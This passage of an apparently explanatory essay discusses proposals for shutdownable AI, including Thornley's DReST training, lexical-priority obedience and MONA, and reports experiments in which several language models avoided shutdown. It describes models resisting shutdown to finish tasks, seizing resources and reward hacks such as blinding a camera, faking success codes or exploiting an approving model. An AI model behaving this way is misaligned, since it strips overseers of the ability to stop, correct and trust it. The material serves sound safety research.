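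Cullen and colleagues had already acknowledged the gap. They reply that an agent that reliably prefers longer rounds might resist shutdown, so rewarding it for the extra coins would defeat the purpose. They also don't expect a deployed agent to choose at random whether to keep working. They expect it to work normally however long it runs, but not to give anything up for more time. They plan to test how much such agents achieve overall, which the experiments so far don't measure.

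The reply works well when people control how long the agent runs. If the supervisor wants the robot to work until six, she can leave it switched on. An agent that no one is watching is harder to handle this way. If the designers count a flat battery as a shutdown, the robot has no reason to spend ten minutes charging so that it can make the afternoon's deliveries. To avoid this, they would have to count only deliberate shutdowns and make sure that the agent made the same distinction.

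Leaving out the probabilities also makes the robot less useful. Say one plan delivers 12 parcels by noon and 20 by six, and another delivers 10 by noon and 25 by six. The sums are 32 and 35, so the robot picks the second plan even if it is 99 per cent certain that someone will switch it off at noon. An ordinary maximiser would pick the first and deliver about two more parcels on average. Designers can weight the lengths differently in advance, but the robot can't adjust those weights when it learns that a shutdown is coming.

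### What it might still do

The agent lacks preferences only about *when* it stops. Suppose that taking over the warehouse's forklifts would let the robot deliver 12 parcels instead of 10 by noon, and 30 instead of 20 by six. Thornley's robot would take them, just as an ordinary robot would, because they help whether it is shut down at noon or at six. The design removes only one of the aims that instrumental convergence predicts, the motive to sacrifice deliveries for survival. The robot still has a motive to gather resources that help it before shutdown.

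The robot might also build other agents, and those might have a preference about shutdown. According to the reply to this objection in the discussion accompanying *Towards shutdownable agents*, missing preferences don't guarantee that this won't happen. If building other agents looked worthwhile no matter when shutdown came, the robot would do it. But the easiest way to build one is to copy itself, and the copies would be missing the same preferences. Making a different kind of agent would take a training process, which people could watch for. An agent of Thornley's kind also wouldn't give up anything to hide its work in order to avoid an early shutdown.

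Thornley intends the design as a backup in case an AI has learned the wrong goals. It would help little if training an agent to lack these preferences were as hard as training it to have the right goals. Thornley thinks it is easier, because the length of a run is simple to observe and so to reward correctly. An agent can cheat a barcode count more easily than it can fool someone about whether a computer is still running. Nobody has yet compared how well the two kinds of training hold up in unfamiliar situations.

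### Is resistance to shutdown common enough to justify the cost?

Thorstad's larger complaint is that the arguments for this kind of training overstate the danger. He argues that existential risk depends on whether an agent would resist shutdown when it was about to cause a catastrophe and someone had asked it to stop, and that the theorems don't cover this case. He gives the example of his dog, which prefers eating something disgusting on a walk to not eating it, but drops it when asked. An AI could similarly prefer to keep running in general but prefer to stop on request, either because the request is evidence of danger or because it cares about what people want.

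Thornley argues that designers would find it hard to train an aversion to tampering with the shutdown button. Thorstad replies that an AI could fall well short of perfect alignment and still care enough about people to heed an urgent warning. He is right that the theorems don't account for such concern. But a second line of defence is meant for cases where that concern is missing, and its value depends on how likely those cases are.

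The experiments don't settle this. Thorstad discusses a study in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Three of the models avoided the shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. When the researchers added an instruction to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the behaviour in three models by explaining more clearly how to comply. Much of the resistance may therefore have come from unclear instructions.

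Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, including Thornley, tested seven current models more broadly in *ShutdownMod* (2026). They inserted a request to stop into recorded coding work and gave each model a way to check that the request was genuine. Across 63,000 tests, the models failed to comply 0.8 per cent of the time on one set of coding tasks, 3.6 per cent on another and 1.4 per cent in real developers' sessions. The highest failure rate was 11.7 per cent, for Qwen 3.8 27B on one of the sets of tasks.

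These rates support Thorstad's view that most models usually stop when asked clearly, but unclear requests don't explain every refusal. In the developers' sessions, 61 per cent of refusals came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. In about a quarter of all refusals there, the model gave the task as its reason. One model treated a warning about its remaining budget as a reason to finish quickly.

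Wanting to finish the current task is a short-term aim, so a robot with a ten-minute horizon could resist shutdown to finish its last nine minutes of packing. Shortening an agent's horizon would therefore do little about this kind of resistance. An agent with no preferences about how long it runs shouldn't give anything up to gain extra minutes, but this is still a prediction, because Biyani and colleagues didn't test any model trained with DReST.

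### Putting the instruction to stop above everything else

An alternative is to let the agent care about its running time but care more about obeying. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) reach this conclusion in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* by analysing a game in which a human knows what she wants and the robot serving her has to learn it from her choices.

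"The Off-Switch Game" proves that if a person always chooses rationally, a robot does best to let her decide whether to switch it off. If she sometimes makes mistakes, the robot will reliably defer only if it keeps track of how uncertain it is about her aims. A robot that is confident it knows better has a reason to overrule her.

The human's preferences may be incomplete, meaning that she can't rank some pairs of options. Developers commonly train models on people's choices between pairs of answers and don't let them say that neither is better. Someone forced to choose may pick one answer today and the other tomorrow. The robot will treat this inconsistency as a mistake and become less willing to defer. Benavoli and colleagues therefore want the robot to learn which pairs she can't rank. Here the human has the incomplete preferences, whereas in Thornley's proposal the AI does.

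Their last requirement is that utility not be measured on a single scale. If the penalty for disobeying an instruction to stop is equivalent to 1,000 parcels, the robot will disobey for 1,001. Enough parcels can outweigh any finite penalty. They propose that the instruction have *lexical priority*, so the robot compares its options by obedience first and considers parcels only to break ties, as a dictionary sorts words by their second letter only when their first letters match.

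This closes the loophole, but such preferences violate continuity, like those of the robot that would make sacrifices to avoid any risk of fire. A strictly obedient robot would give up a whole day's deliveries to reduce its chance of missing an instruction by one in a billion. In practice, designers would have to decide which risks of disobedience are too small to count, and obedience would then no longer have absolute priority.

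An AI that obeys absolutely will also obey anyone who can fake the instruction. Biyani and colleagues hid stop requests in files and other data that models read while working, and gave the models no way to check the source. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in response to 26 of the 32 requests, while Qwen 3.8 27B stopped for none. Several of the models that complied best with genuine requests were also the easiest to fool. Any design that makes an AI easy to stop therefore needs a reliable way to verify who is asking.

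### Letting an overseer look ahead

MONA stands for "myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval". It targets reward hacks that take several steps, in which an agent does something now so that it can collect an undeserved reward later. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages this because it gives an action credit for all the discounted reward that follows. MONA gives an action credit only for its immediate reward $R_{t+1}$ and for an overseer's approval $A_t$, which reflects how much good the overseer expects the action to do later:

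$$R_{t+1}+A_t$$

Suppose the barcode-scanning robot can turn a camera towards the wall. This earns nothing at the time, but lets the robot scan the same parcel unnoticed for the next hour and collect 20 units of reward. (The figures are invented for this example.) Ordinary training credits the camera turn with much of that reward. Under MONA, the overseer sees the robot turning a camera to the wall and doesn't approve, so the action earns nothing.

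Mending the conveyor could still earn the robot a positive reward. The robot loses one parcel now and gains two extra parcels fifty minutes later. If the overseer expects this and gives an approval worth 2, mending earns −1 + 2 = 1, and the robot learns to do it even though it gives the later parcels no weight. A low discount factor couldn't separate the two cases this way.

The overseer has to judge the step by what she foresees, not by how things turned out. If she waits an hour, sees an excellent scan count and then approves of everything that led to it, she is rewarding the turning of the camera for its later results, which restores the incentive to turn it.

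An AI trained with MONA doesn't learn good ideas that its overseer can't recognise as good. If she wrongly thinks the repair is worth only half a parcel, it earns −0.5 and the robot stops doing it. Under ordinary training, the robot would have kept doing it, because it would have been rewarded for the extra parcels that arrived. This matters most when an AI understands its work better than its overseers do, because its best ideas are then the ones they are least able to judge in advance.

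MONA also doesn't prevent single-step tricks, such as ending a program with a success code before the tests run. If a model writes a plausible but misleading explanation that wins immediate approval, MONA will reward the model for it. Like other short-sighted training, MONA doesn't guarantee that the model's aims will be short-term.

### Would either limit survive competition?

In Thornley's design, the agent looks ahead for itself. It can plan a whole day's work, and plan it better than its supervisor, as long as it doesn't give anything up to change when the day ends. In MONA, the overseer looks ahead instead. This gives people a say over steps that Thornley's agent would take freely, such as seizing the forklifts, but it makes the agent's long-term skill depend on theirs.

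Having a person judge every action takes a lot of time when the agent does long autonomous work. A sixteen-hour task with one action a minute has 960 actions to judge in a single training run. At thirty seconds each, that takes a person eight hours, and training may need thousands of runs. Developers could have another model approve the actions, but the agent may then learn to exploit that model's errors, as happened when language models checked answers in the experiments on damaged rewards.

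They could also make each step longer. If a step is an hour's work and the overseer judges only the result, the overseer makes 16 judgements instead of 960, but the agent can turn the camera and benefit from it within one step. A company could keep using MONA in name while lengthening the steps to keep up with competitors, and each extension would bring back some of the hacks the method was meant to prevent. The limit is most likely to weaken this way, because nobody would have to decide to abandon it.

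Missing preferences reduce an agent's usefulness less in ordinary use, because customers can decide how long to keep it running. In the grid experiments, the DReST agents overtook the others on new grids within a tenth of the training. The pressure to add the missing preferences would be stronger in jobs where staying on is part of the work, such as defending a network against intruders who are trying to switch the defender off. An agent that wouldn't give anything up to stay on would be a poor choice for that job.

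Later training could unintentionally undo the design. The agents trained with an ordinary reward all ended up with a Neutrality of zero, because they learned to prefer whichever length earned more reward. If developers gave a model DReST training and then months of ordinary training on long tasks, where running longer usually earns more reward, they might teach it the preference they had just removed. Developers have a strong commercial reason to train models on long tasks, and the experiments haven't tested whether the effect of DReST would last through such training.
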